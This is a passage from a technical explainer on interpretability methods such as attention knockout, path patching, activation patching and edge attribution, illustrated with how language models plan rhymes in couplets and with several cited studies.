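If the positions with substantial weight have the same $g$, the main terms cancel and the gradient is close to zero. In the couplet example, the gradient for the newline is only $0.6 \times 0.1 \times (1 - 0) = 0.06$, although the newline supplies two thirds of the signal. For a single head, the gradient is $a(1-a)(v-m)$, which is the knockout effect multiplied by $1-a$. It therefore understates the newline's role even more than knockout does.

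To fix this, they flatten the softmax while computing the gradient, which approximates the effect of suppressing several scores at once. They add that if an intervention would change only one score, the effect of changing that score alone is the right one to estimate.

For a couplet, self-repair is another reason to block the newline and the cue together as well as separately. In the example, blocking the newline when the cue is already blocked reduces the signal from 0.86 to 0. It also helps to check the attention weights in the unedited run, where the head gave the newline 0.6 of its attention while the cue was available, so the newline was more than a backup.

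### Which heads and which layers

Geva and colleagues blocked all heads at once. This is the right way to test whether any information passes directly between two positions, because a single open head might carry it. But it also removes everything else the newline supplies, such as the fact that a new line of verse has begun. Blocking a few heads, as Gandikota and colleagues did with 16 in their picture task, is more selective, but if it has no effect, the remaining heads may have carried the information.

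Blocking a single layer can easily miss an effect. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention from the last position to the non-subject words made a noticeable difference with wider windows of layers, but not with a one-layer window. The last position can get the same information in the next layer, or may already have got it in the previous one. They used windows to reduce this leakage, but a window of 9 layers out of 48 leaves attention unblocked in more than four fifths of the layers.

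A researcher can instead block attention at every layer from some depth upward, and vary the starting layer to find how late the block can start and still change the answer. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, did this with models answering multiple-choice questions about pictures. They stopped all text tokens after the picture from attending to it, from a given layer to the top. Half of the answers that depended on the picture survived when the block started at about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 13 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and layer 22 of 48 in Gemma 4. By those depths, the text tokens already contained the picture information required for the surviving answers.

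They checked these depths with a different intervention. They gave the model a blurred or darkened picture that made it answer wrongly, then replaced its internal states for that picture with those from a run on the clean version. This stopped correcting the answer at about layer 10 in LLaVA-1.5 and about layer 14 in Qwen2-VL, close to the knockout results. In Gemma 4, the two methods matched on one set of questions but differed by about four layers on another, and the uncertainty was too large to tell whether that difference was real.

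The choice of layers also affects what information the block removes. In the earlier example of a 40-layer model that assembles "rabbit" at the newline in layer 20, blocking layers 21 to 40 cuts off the word, but lower layers can still pass on simpler facts about the line break. Blocking layers 1 to 20 stops the lower layers from passing on those facts but lets the word through. Only a block on all 40 layers closes the direct route completely, but it is the most likely to disturb the model in other ways.

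### Which tokens, and when

A knockout can stop only the final position from reading the plan position, or it can stop every later token. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, found a case where this choice mattered. They collected 2,323 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly when given one picture, but no longer answered reliably once they added five irrelevant ones. Stopping all text tokens from reading the irrelevant pictures in layers 9 to 17 recovered 47% of these questions, while stopping only the position that outputs the answer recovered 3%.

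The likely reason is that information from the irrelevant pictures had reached the answer position indirectly, through the question tokens. A couplet study that blocked only "starving" could miss a plan in the same way. Extending the block on all text tokens from these 9 layers to all 28 raised the recovery only to 57%, so here the choice of tokens mattered much more than whether the block covered a middle window or the whole network.

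Huynh and colleagues also measured how much harm the block itself did, using 4,118 questions that the model had answered correctly despite the irrelevant pictures. When text tokens were stopped from reading those pictures, the model got 5% of the questions wrong. With a different mask, which stopped each picture's tokens from reading anything before that picture, it got 57% wrong. Experiments on couplets need a similar check, because if a block makes the model write ungrammatical lines, the rhyme rate will fall whether or not the block removed a plan.

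A mask can apply while the model processes the prompt, or only while it generates its answer. A mask applied only during generation leaves the prompt's stored keys and values in place, including any copies of the blocked information that the model made while processing the prompt.

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a 64-layer model, needs access to a picture while processing a question and while answering it. They asked the model how many objects of a certain colour the picture contained. When the model gave only the final number, blocking it from reading the picture while it answered did not reduce accuracy at any layer. Blocking the words of the question from reading the picture did reduce accuracy if the block started below about layer 44. Researchers who applied the mask only during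 generation would have found no effect and might have concluded that the model didn't need the picture.

When the model reasoned step by step before answering, however, accuracy fell if it lost access to the picture at the start of its answer. The drop was about a third smaller if the model had already written 32 tokens, and small after 64. In a related task, overall accuracy did not drop if the model lost access after writing down the colours it needed. By then it was presumably relying on its own words, much as "like" in the couplet could lead to an animal without further input from the newline.

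But the model also used information beyond the written words. Osaka and colleagues gave it the same first 64 tokens of an answer under two conditions, then removed access to the picture from token 65 onward. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% if the question's words had been able to read the picture, and from 80% to 66% if they had not. Since the visible text was identical, something in the stored states must have reduced the loss. Osaka and colleagues caution that a loss of zero can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out.

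For a couplet, blocking the second line's tokens from attending to the newline leaves the newline's own state intact, as the test requires. But the newline's information can bypass the mask if other tokens stand between the newline and the start of the mask. A chat format may insert markers between the user's text and the model's reply, and those markers can attend to the newline while the model processes the prompt. The same problem occurs if the mask starts halfway through the line, after "His hunger was" has already had access to the newline. To test whether the newline gets its information from "grab it", the researcher has to block attention from the newline to those words during prompt processing, before the newline's state exists.

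### Models with recurrent layers

Knockout works only if attention is the only route between positions, which isn't true in some newer models. Bhutani and colleagues left Qwen3.5 out of their knockout comparison in November 2026 for this reason. Three of every four layers in that model are a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses ordinary attention. They could still include the model in their experiments on restoring internal states, because those don't require an attention edge.

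A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a single memory of fixed size instead of looking back at each earlier token. According to *DeltaTrace* (2026), at every token the layer lets part of the old memory fade, corrects what the memory holds for the current key, and then reads the memory with a query. By the time the model reaches "starving", whatever the layer wrote at the newline has gone through an update at every word in between. The layer has no separate score between "starving" and the newline that a researcher could set to $-\infty$.

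If we masked only the attention layers of such a model, most of its layers could still carry the plan. A drop in the rhyme rate would still be informative, but we could conclude very little from the absence of one. *TokenGate* (2026), a method for speeding up models by discarding prompt tokens, had the same problem in Qwen3.5-2B. In the layers above the point of discarding, it builds the recurrent memory from only the remaining tokens, as though the discarded ones had never appeared.

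The mathematics is clearest for Mamba-2, another recurrent design. Apart from a term that depends only on the current token, a head computes

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} K_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad K_{ts} = (C_t^{\top} B_s)\, \exp\!\Big(A \sum_{r=s+1}^{t} \Delta_r\Big)\, \Delta_s$$

where $x_s$ is what token $s$ writes and $A$ is negative. $B_s$ and $C_t$ control writing and reading. Each later token $r$ shrinks the earlier content by a factor $\exp(A\Delta_r)$, and the size of the step $\Delta_r$ depends on the input.

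*Sightline* (2026) shows that an earlier token $s^*$ can influence the output both through what it writes to memory and by fading what was already there. Deleting what it wrote changes the output by exactly $K_{ts^*} x_{s^*}$, which resembles cutting an attention edge. Deleting only the fading changes the output by $(e^{F} - 1)\sum_{s < s^*} K_{ts}\, x_s$, where $F = |A|\Delta_{s^*}$. If the newline halves the memory, then $e^F = 2$, and removing the fading doubles everything the first line contributes, including the sound of "grab it". The newline would then affect the rhyme even if no later token used anything it had written. Attention has no comparable effect, because a token with a very small weight $a$ can change the output only by $a(v-m)$, which is also small.

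*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports an attempt to cut single links between tokens in Mamba models by subtracting one token's contribution from a later token's state. The model could often still refer to the supposedly blocked token. Mamba has a short convolution that mixes each token into the next three. Those three tokens can pass the information on, and a nonlinear function after the convolution makes their share hard to subtract.

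Endy, Grosbard and colleagues had more success in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) by setting the equivalent of $K_{ts}$ to zero across nine layers at a time. On 672 factual prompts, stopping the last token from reading the subject in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Only GPT-2 depended strongly on the first token. This fits an attention sink, since Mamba has no softmax that forces weights to add up to one.

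For the same reason, zeroing a link in Mamba doesn't rescale anything. The edit corresponds to the 0.30 in the couplet example, while the same experiment on GPT-2 corresponds to the 0.75, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable. Stopping the last token from reading itself in the top nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. This remains unexplained, which is a reason to be careful with any single result from this method.

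Other studies edit the whole memory. *Just MLPs* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3.5-4B that lets the model process a picture and then resets the memory in each recurrent layer to its value just before the picture. A separate mask stops the attention layers from reading the picture. Resetting the memory around the newline in the same way would remove both what the newline wrote and the fading it caused. But all later tokens share that memory, so the reset would affect all of them, not only "starving".

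*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports that attention and recurrent memory serve different functions in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. With only the recurrent memory of an earlier text, the models failed completely at retrieving exact items from it. Without that memory, they lost track of the language, persona and tone they were supposed to use. If couplets work the same way, a specific planned word would have to reach later tokens through the attention layers, and knockout can block that route.

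The recurrent layers may still control which item the attention layers retrieve. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested this with prompts that required a hybrid model to look up an entry in a list. Copying the memory of three particular recurrent layers from another prompt, just before the last token, made the model retrieve the other prompt's entry in 99% of cases. Copying the memory of other groups of recurrent layers had no effect. Masking the attention edge in such a model would block the entry but would not show that the recurrent memory had selected it.

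## How does path patching send a different plan along one route?

Path patching changes the information sent along a route, whereas attention knockout blocks the route. It builds on activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model (the source run) into another (the target run). Here the target run uses the carrot poem, and the source run starts from a first line that ends in "fright" and has the same number of tokens as the original.

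### Replacing the whole newline state

Suppose a researcher replaces the newline's residual stream at layer 20 with the one from the source run, and the second line then ends in "night". Something in the newline's state must have changed the rhyme. But the patch also changes the keys and values that every head at every later token can read, and it can change the next word, "His". So "night" could have appeared because heads at "starving" read the newline, because heads at "like" read it and passed the rhyme on, or because the line began with a different word and continued differently.

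*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes two cases in which patching component A gives the same result. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B also reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching only the direct path from A to C distinguishes the cases, because that path exists only in the second. Here A is the newline, B is "like" and C is "starving".

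The patch also carries over every other difference between the two poems, including subject and mood, so the choice of source prompt matters. Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the original one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing a key word with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it doesn't normally enter, and they recommend swapping words.

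In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 small continues "The organization estimates that 50-" with another number 88.1% of the time. When the researchers fed all its attention heads a noisy version of the number, this fell to 26.9%. When they fed the heads a different number, it stayed at 88.1%, although the predicted numbers changed. Patching in a rhyme from another poem should likewise leave the model writing verse.

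### The four passes

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their source prompts had the same structure but three unrelated names. They measured the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

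Each test has a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream from which the model makes its prediction. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt and save those too.
3. Run the target prompt again with the sender's output from the source run. Freeze every other attention head, which means forcing it to repeat its output from step 2. Recompute the feedforward layers and normalization, and save what each receiver would now get as input.
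4. Run the target prompt once more with nothing frozen. Replace only the receivers' inputs with the ones from step 3, let everything after them respond, and measure the output.

Freezing the heads in step 3 blocks every route from the sender through another head to the receiver. The change can still pass through feedforward layers, so a "direct" path may include further processing. This suits the couplet because recomputing the feedforward layers cannot create a route through "like", but it does allow the newline's own feedforward layers to turn a sound into a word before a later token reads it.

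When the receiver is the final residual stream, the frozen heads also cannot compensate for the change. Wang and colleagues found three heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, that attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Knocking out all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Path patching had already identified the three by their large direct effects. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of them with ordinary activation patching and concluded that finding the whole mechanism requires path patching and manual inspection.

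### Giving each path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Take a small network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. They give each appearance its own label:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

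If all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. If $x_3$ comes from the source prompt and the rest come from the target prompt, source content travels only along the path through both layers. In the couplet, the path from the first line through the newline to "starving" could start from "fright", while the direct path to "starving" still starts from "grab it".

Wang and colleagues change one path and look for a large effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually do the reverse. They keep the original input on the paths they believe to be important, change the input on all the others, and check that the output stays the same. Their score is

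$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change after patching the other paths}}{\text{average change after patching all paths}}$$

A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but it doesn't show that they are the only ones the model uses. Similarly, in a vote among identical voters, any majority decides the result however the others vote. A path through the newline could score close to 100% even if the model also reads the cue in every normal run. To find out whether the model reads the cue, the researcher still has to change the cue's path by itself.

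### Patching the value, the key or the query

A researcher can apply the same idea to a single attention edge, here from "starving" to the newline in one head. The head at "starving" receives a replacement value, key or query for this edge, while every other token still reads the original newline. The newline's residual stream doesn't change, so the model still predicts "His".

As before, let $a$ be the weight on the newline, $v$ its value, and $m$ the weighted average of the other values. Let $s$ be the score before the softmax, and mark patched quantities with a star. Patching the value changes the head's output by

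$$\Delta o = a\,(v^* - v)$$

Patching the key, or using a different query for this edge alone, changes only the score. The head's output then changes by

$$\Delta o = (a^* - a)(v - m), \qquad a^* = \frac{a\,e^{\,s^*-s}}{1 - a + a\,e^{\,s^*-s}}$$

Knockout is the extreme case of the second formula, where $s^*$ is $-\infty$ and $a^*$ is zero.

In the earlier example, the head gave the newline a weight of 0.6, the cue 0.3 and the first token 0.1. Their values were 1, 1 and 0. A value of 1 meant full support for the rhyme with "grab it", and here $-1$ means equally strong support for the rhyme with "fright". The patched weights in this table are invented.

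| Edit | Newline weight | Cue weight | First-token weight | Newline value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Patch the value | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.30 |
| Patch the key | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Patch the whole query | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Patch key and value | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.40 |
| Knock out the newline | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.75 |

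Patching the value changes the content the head copies from the newline. The output falls by 1.20, from 0.90 to −0.30, whereas knockout lowers it by only 0.15. Patching keeps the attention weights fixed, so the cue cannot gain weight and offset the change. The drop divided by the change in the value (1.20 / 2) is 0.6, which is the newline's share of the attention.

Patching also tests a more specific prediction than knockout does. The output has changed sign, so the head now favours the rhyme from the other poem. As in Ma and Rui's test, general damage would be unlikely to produce that particular rhyme, though a patch can sometimes create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. A useful control is to patch from a poem with the same rhyme as the target but a different subject, which should leave the rhyme signal unchanged.

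Patching the **key** affects whether the head attends to the newline. If the source is another couplet, this may have no effect, since both keys could mark the end of a line of verse. A key from a line break in a shopping list would be a better test. In the table, that key lowers the newline's weight to 0.2, but the output falls only to 0.80 because the head reads the cue instead.

Patching the query changes which information the head attends to. A query from the middle of a line, for example, might not pick out a rhyme at all. Replacing the whole query changes every token's attention score, so the formula above no longer applies. In the table, most of the attention moves to the first token.

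Patching the key and value together gives 0.40, a smaller drop than patching the value alone, because the patched key makes the head attend less to the newline and so take in less of the changed value. Replacing the newline's whole state changes both the key and the value, so it can understate how much the head normally takes from the newline.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the three inputs separately in a two-layer model without feedforward layers. After the words "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the model predicts "bad" again. In the simplest explanation, an early head marks "bad" as the token after "so". Later heads at the second "so" then find "bad" by that mark and copy it. The value would depend only on the word "bad", the query only on the word "so", and the key only on the early head. These claims explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the later heads' effect when tested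 one at a time, but only 28.2% when tested together. After the researchers added more paths, including some that let the later heads match several preceding words, the combined explanation reached 73.5%. A simple account of how "starving" finds and reads the newline could be just as incomplete.

### The write edge and the read edge

Retrieval needs at least two attention edges. The *write edge* carries information from the cue to the newline, where it is used to store the plan. The *read edge* carries the plan from the newline to a later token.

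To test the write edge:

1. Run the source poem and save the keys and values at its rhyme word, "fright".
2. Run the target poem, but let the newline read those keys and values in place of the ones at "it". Every other token still reads the original cue.
3. Use a probe to check whether the newline's state now indicates the source rhyme, and check whether the second line ends in that rhyme.

To test the read edge:

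1. Run the source poem and save the keys and values at its newline.
2. Run the target poem with the forced text "His hunger was like a starving". Let only "starving" read the saved newline, while the other tokens read the original.
3. Compare the model's scores for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "fright".

As with knockout, the researcher should run each test across every head and layer before narrowing it down. The probe step is necessary because the ending depends on both edges. If the newline takes up the source rhyme but the ending doesn't change, the plan may be stored but never used. If the ending changes only in the second test, the newline probably gets its information from somewhere other than the rhyme word, such as a comma that already holds a copy.

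Two positive results don't prove that the same information crosses both edges, because separate causal links don't always form a chain, as Mueller's hiker shows. A researcher can test the chain directly by taking the newline state from step 2 of the write test and letting only "starving" read it. The only information from the source poem in that state entered through the write edge.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains both kinds of edge. The second "John" works like a plan position. Heads at that token attend to the first "John", or to the word after it, and store information from there at the second "John". Heads at the last token, "to", then read the second "John", which gets an average of 0.51 of their attention. Wang and colleagues call these S-Inhibition Heads, because they make the Name Mover Heads attend less to the subject of the sentence. Path patching showed that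 the S-Inhibition Heads depend mostly on the values they read, and to some extent on the keys. They affect the Name Mover Heads by changing those heads' queries. When the researchers patched that route, the Name Mover Heads shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

These edges mostly carry a location. When the researchers changed where the first "John" appeared to be in the output of the writing heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the reading heads. Changing the name but not its location had less than 8% of that effect. The later token therefore retrieves a pointer that helps it find "Mary" elsewhere, and a newline could hold something similar instead of a finished word.

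"Interpretability in the Wild" replaces the output of the S-Inhibition Heads to measure their token and position signals separately. It uses ordinary activation patching because the later heads influence one another, and path patching would hide this by freezing them. The paper's table shows the logit difference for each combination of signals.

| Signal about which name to avoid | Original location | Reversed location |
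|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is a real case of the sign change shown in the one-head example. The location signal mattered more than twice as much as the name signal.

### Changing a normal run and repairing a changed one

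All the patches so far put changed content into a normal run. This is called *noising*, and it tests whether the original content was necessary for the behaviour. Researchers can also start from a run in which the whole first line is different and restore one normal activation. This is called *denoising*, and it tests whether the original content in that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

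Suppose the newline and the cue both have a value of −1 in the changed run, so the head's output is −0.90. Restoring the newline's value raises the output to $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.30$. The change is again 1.20, because with fixed weights the output is a weighted sum.

Noising and denoising can still lead to different conclusions if we look only at the word the model writes. Suppose the forced text already favours "rabbit", so the model writes it whenever the head's output is above −0.50. Noising lowers the output from 0.90 to −0.30, and the model still writes "rabbit". Denoising raises it from −0.90 to 0.30, and the model switches back to "rabbit". The noising result would suggest that the newline doesn't matter, while the denoising result would suggest that it restores the rhyme by itself.

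The two directions also differ in how much of a route they test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to repair the behaviour, because the link from the head to the neuron then recovers on its own. In the noising direction, all three paths have to stay intact. Similarly, restoring the original newline on the read edge restores whatever the write edge put there. If "rabbit" comes back, the newline holds something useful, which could have come from any part of the first line.

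### How to measure the effect

For the couplet, the logit difference could be the score for "rabbit" minus the score for "night". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on the sentences about Mary and John thus corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, although "Mary" had an average probability of only 49%. To compare results across prompts, researchers convert the difference into a fraction recovered:

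$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{changed}}}{LD_{\text{normal}} - LD_{\text{changed}}}$$

A patch scores 0 if it has no effect in the changed run and 1 if it fully restores the normal preference. If we measure the head's output instead of the logit difference, restoring the newline recovers $(0.30 + 0.90)/(0.90 + 0.90)$, or two thirds. This fraction is unreliable when the normal and changed runs hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

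Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that work against that answer. If "rabbit" already has almost no probability in the changed run, a patch that makes it less likely can't lower its probability much further. A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predictions change overall, but not whether they move towards the source rhyme.

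One pair of words is a narrow measure for poetry, because a patch might make the model write "light" or "bright", which the score for "night" could miss. Comparing the total probability of words in each rhyme family would catch this, and researchers can also record the exact word. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer to measure the size of the change in each example before averaging, so that opposite effects in different examples don't cancel.

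### Scoring every edge at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for each edge. Even GPT-2 small has about 10,000 edges between its components, counting each edge once for all tokens, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) counted edges separately at each position and found an average of about 593,000 for GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 25.7 million.

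Edge attribution patching is a faster method that estimates all the effects from gradients. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Multiplying each gradient by the difference between the source and target activations estimates the effect of the full patch.

The usual form of this method adds up an edge's scores over all tokens, so it can't show whether "starving" reads the newline. Adding up the scores also distorts the ranking of edges. Positive and negative effects at different tokens cancel, and an edge with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token. In GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues found that cancellation alone replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while repeating the same ranking on different data replaced 3.9%.

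Their position-aware version scores the value, key and query of every link between tokens. For each one, it computes the head's patched output $z^*$ exactly, including the effect of the softmax. It then uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

$$M_{\text{patched}} - M \approx (z^* - z)^{\top}\, \nabla_{z} M$$

Here $z$ is the head's normal output and $M$ is the outcome, such as the logit difference. In the one-head example, the method would calculate the exact changes, −1.20 for the value patch and −0.10 for the key patch, but would estimate their effect on the final prediction.

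To test the method, Haklay and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring edges and checked how often the reduced model still gave the full model's answer. They used 500 examples to choose the edges and another 500 to test them. On the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, the position-aware version matched the older method's performance with orders of magnitude fewer edges. It also needed far fewer edges on the Mary-and-John task in both models, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

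These results support the overall ranking of edges, but they don't show how accurate any single score is, because the researchers didn't compare the scores with exact patching. In the gender-bias task, some of the smaller sets of edges often gave the correct answer where the full model gave the biased one. So a high-scoring set can still leave out parts that change the model's behaviour.

The gradient can also be misleading when the outcome doesn't change at a steady rate. If the model already has more than enough evidence for "rabbit", a small change at the newline may have almost no effect, even though a complete replacement would change the rhyme. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to average the gradient at several points between the source and target inputs. But as Edin and colleagues point out, such methods still score each edge separately, so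 redundant routes may get low scores.

Texts of different lengths are also hard to compare, because the tenth token of one poem may do a different job from the tenth token of another. Haklay and colleagues group tokens into labelled spans, which must come in the same order in every example. Couplets suit this method because they can be divided into the rhyme word, the newline, the middle of the second line and the word before the rhyme. But the method adds up the scores within a span, so opposite effects at "hunger" and "like" could still cancel.

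Brunello, Sassella and Carman (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored whole paths instead of single edges. In GPT-2 small, replacing a path's content with content from another prompt identified the relevant parts of the model better than removing the path did. They found no significant difference in Qwen2.5, so the advantage of replacement may depend on the model or the task.

Even an accurate search may not find a unique answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sets of edges from five Pythia models that were copying a token from earlier in the text. The sets looked different but were largely interchangeable. If a search leaves out the edge between the newline and "starving", it may have found another route that works equally well. They also found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the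 selected edges, could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In a couplet, keeping all edges out of the newline would include the ones to "hunger" and "like", so success would not show that "starving" reads the newline directly. An automatic search is therefore best used to shortlist edges, which the researcher can then test individually with exact patches.

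## Do later tokens use what is stored at the end of the line?

In May 2026, Ma and Rui tested 14 models with public weights, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters: six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, four of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Meta's Llama 3. In the largest model of each family, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the newline. But when they replaced the newline's state with one from a line with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to the new rhyme.

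### Decoding the rhyme

To train and test the probes, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets on varied subjects. They then cut the second lines and had each model complete them, always choosing the most likely next token. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe multiplies the state at one layer and position by a matrix of learned weights, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It was trained to predict the rhyming word the model went on to write.

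Any token in a poem may carry some information about the rhyme, so it is useful to compare the newline with the first token of the second line. Ma and Rui measured the newline's lead in accuracy at the layer where it was largest. In Gemma 3, the lead grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. The newline had no clear lead in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Picking the best of several dozen layers inflates these figures somewhat, but could hardly account for a lead of 38 points.

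These probes can't show whether the newline holds a chosen word or only a copied sound, or whether any later token reads it.

### Swapping the newline's state

The patching experiments used five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in words with similar meanings: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. The two lines in a pair share a subject and a mood, so the patch carries over little apart from the rhyme. The prompts also supply the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so any effect of patching the newline can't come from changing those words.

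For every pair, layer and position, they sampled 20 completions and counted the lines that rhymed with the source word. For example, one patch at the rhyme word made the model continue a line about "fright" with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

Patching one layer at a time shows at which layers information moves between tokens. If a researcher replaces the state of "fright" at layer 35, heads in lower layers have already read the original, and only heads in higher layers can read the replacement. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the rhyme word to the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word kept working across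 the layers, while patching the newline had almost no effect.

Patching the comma between "fright" and the newline in Gemma-3-27B had almost no effect at any layer, so if the comma holds a copy of the rhyme, it doesn't outweigh the other sources.

The 63% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78%. The interval comes from resampling whole pairs, because twenty completions of the same prompt are not independent tests. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90%.

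They also replaced the state at one token in all layers at once. The table shows the percentage of 100 lines that took the source rhyme.

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
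| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

In Gemma 3, the 12B model follows a changed rhyme word as reliably as the 27B model does, but it never follows a changed newline. Qwen3's few successes at the newline are probably chance rhymes, since the smallest model had seven of them but followed the rhyme word only once.

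No patch can redirect every line, because these models don't always rhyme. For Gemma-3-27B, the 85% from patching the rhyme word is a practical ceiling, and the 67% from patching the newline is about four fifths of that.

The two baselines replaced the state at the rhyme word with either zeros or a state from the unrelated weather sentence. Both gave rates near zero at every layer in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, with 95% upper limits of at most 17%. Real patches on the fright and fear pair peaked at 90% in Qwen3-32B and 96% in Gemma-3-27B. The baselines cover only the rhyme word. The closest equivalent for the newline is a later experiment in which patching random attention heads there never produced the source rhyme.

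### What the 63% measures

Later tokens can still read "fright" while the newline is patched, so the 63% measures how often the model follows the newline when the two conflict. It does not measure the newline's share of the rhyme information in an ordinary couplet.

These two quantities can differ widely. Suppose later tokens get 55% of their rhyme signal from the rhyme word and 45% from the newline, and the stronger signal always determines the rhyme. Swapping the newline would never change the rhyme, even though the newline supplies nearly half of the signal. If the shares were reversed, swapping it would change the rhyme every time.

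The near-zero results are therefore less conclusive than they look. Ma and Rui conclude that every model except Gemma-3-27B relies on the rhyme word throughout. Their data show that the rhyme word has more influence than the newline in those models, but the newline could still contribute or serve as a backup. Ruling this out would require patching the newline while also stopping later tokens from reading the rhyme word.

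The Gemma result has the opposite limitation. The newline clearly can determine the rhyme when it conflicts with other sources, but the model doesn't need it to rhyme well. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma still rhymes well when later tokens can't read the newline.

The success rate also depends on the strength of the intervention. As a cross-check, Ma and Rui steered the models with the average difference between lines in two rhyme groups, multiplied by 1.5. Steering at the newline in Gemma-3-27B succeeded in 85 to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40, compared with 63% for patching. The same method still had no visible effect at the newline in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

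### Five heads that write to the newline

The next step was to look for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one head at a time in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. The heads were then ranked by their attention weight from the newline to the rhyme word. The top three were head 4 in layer 30 (about 0.99) and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 (about 0.97 and 0.95).

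Replacing the output of these three heads at the newline with their output from the source run still changed almost nothing. Replacing the output of five heads raised the rate to 46%. The three heads may still carry rhyme information. When only their output was replaced, the other two heads still delivered the original rhyme, so the newline may have received a mixture in which the original was strong enough to prevail.

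They then used a two-stage form of path patching to trace the rhyme from the rhyme word, through the chosen heads, to the newline:

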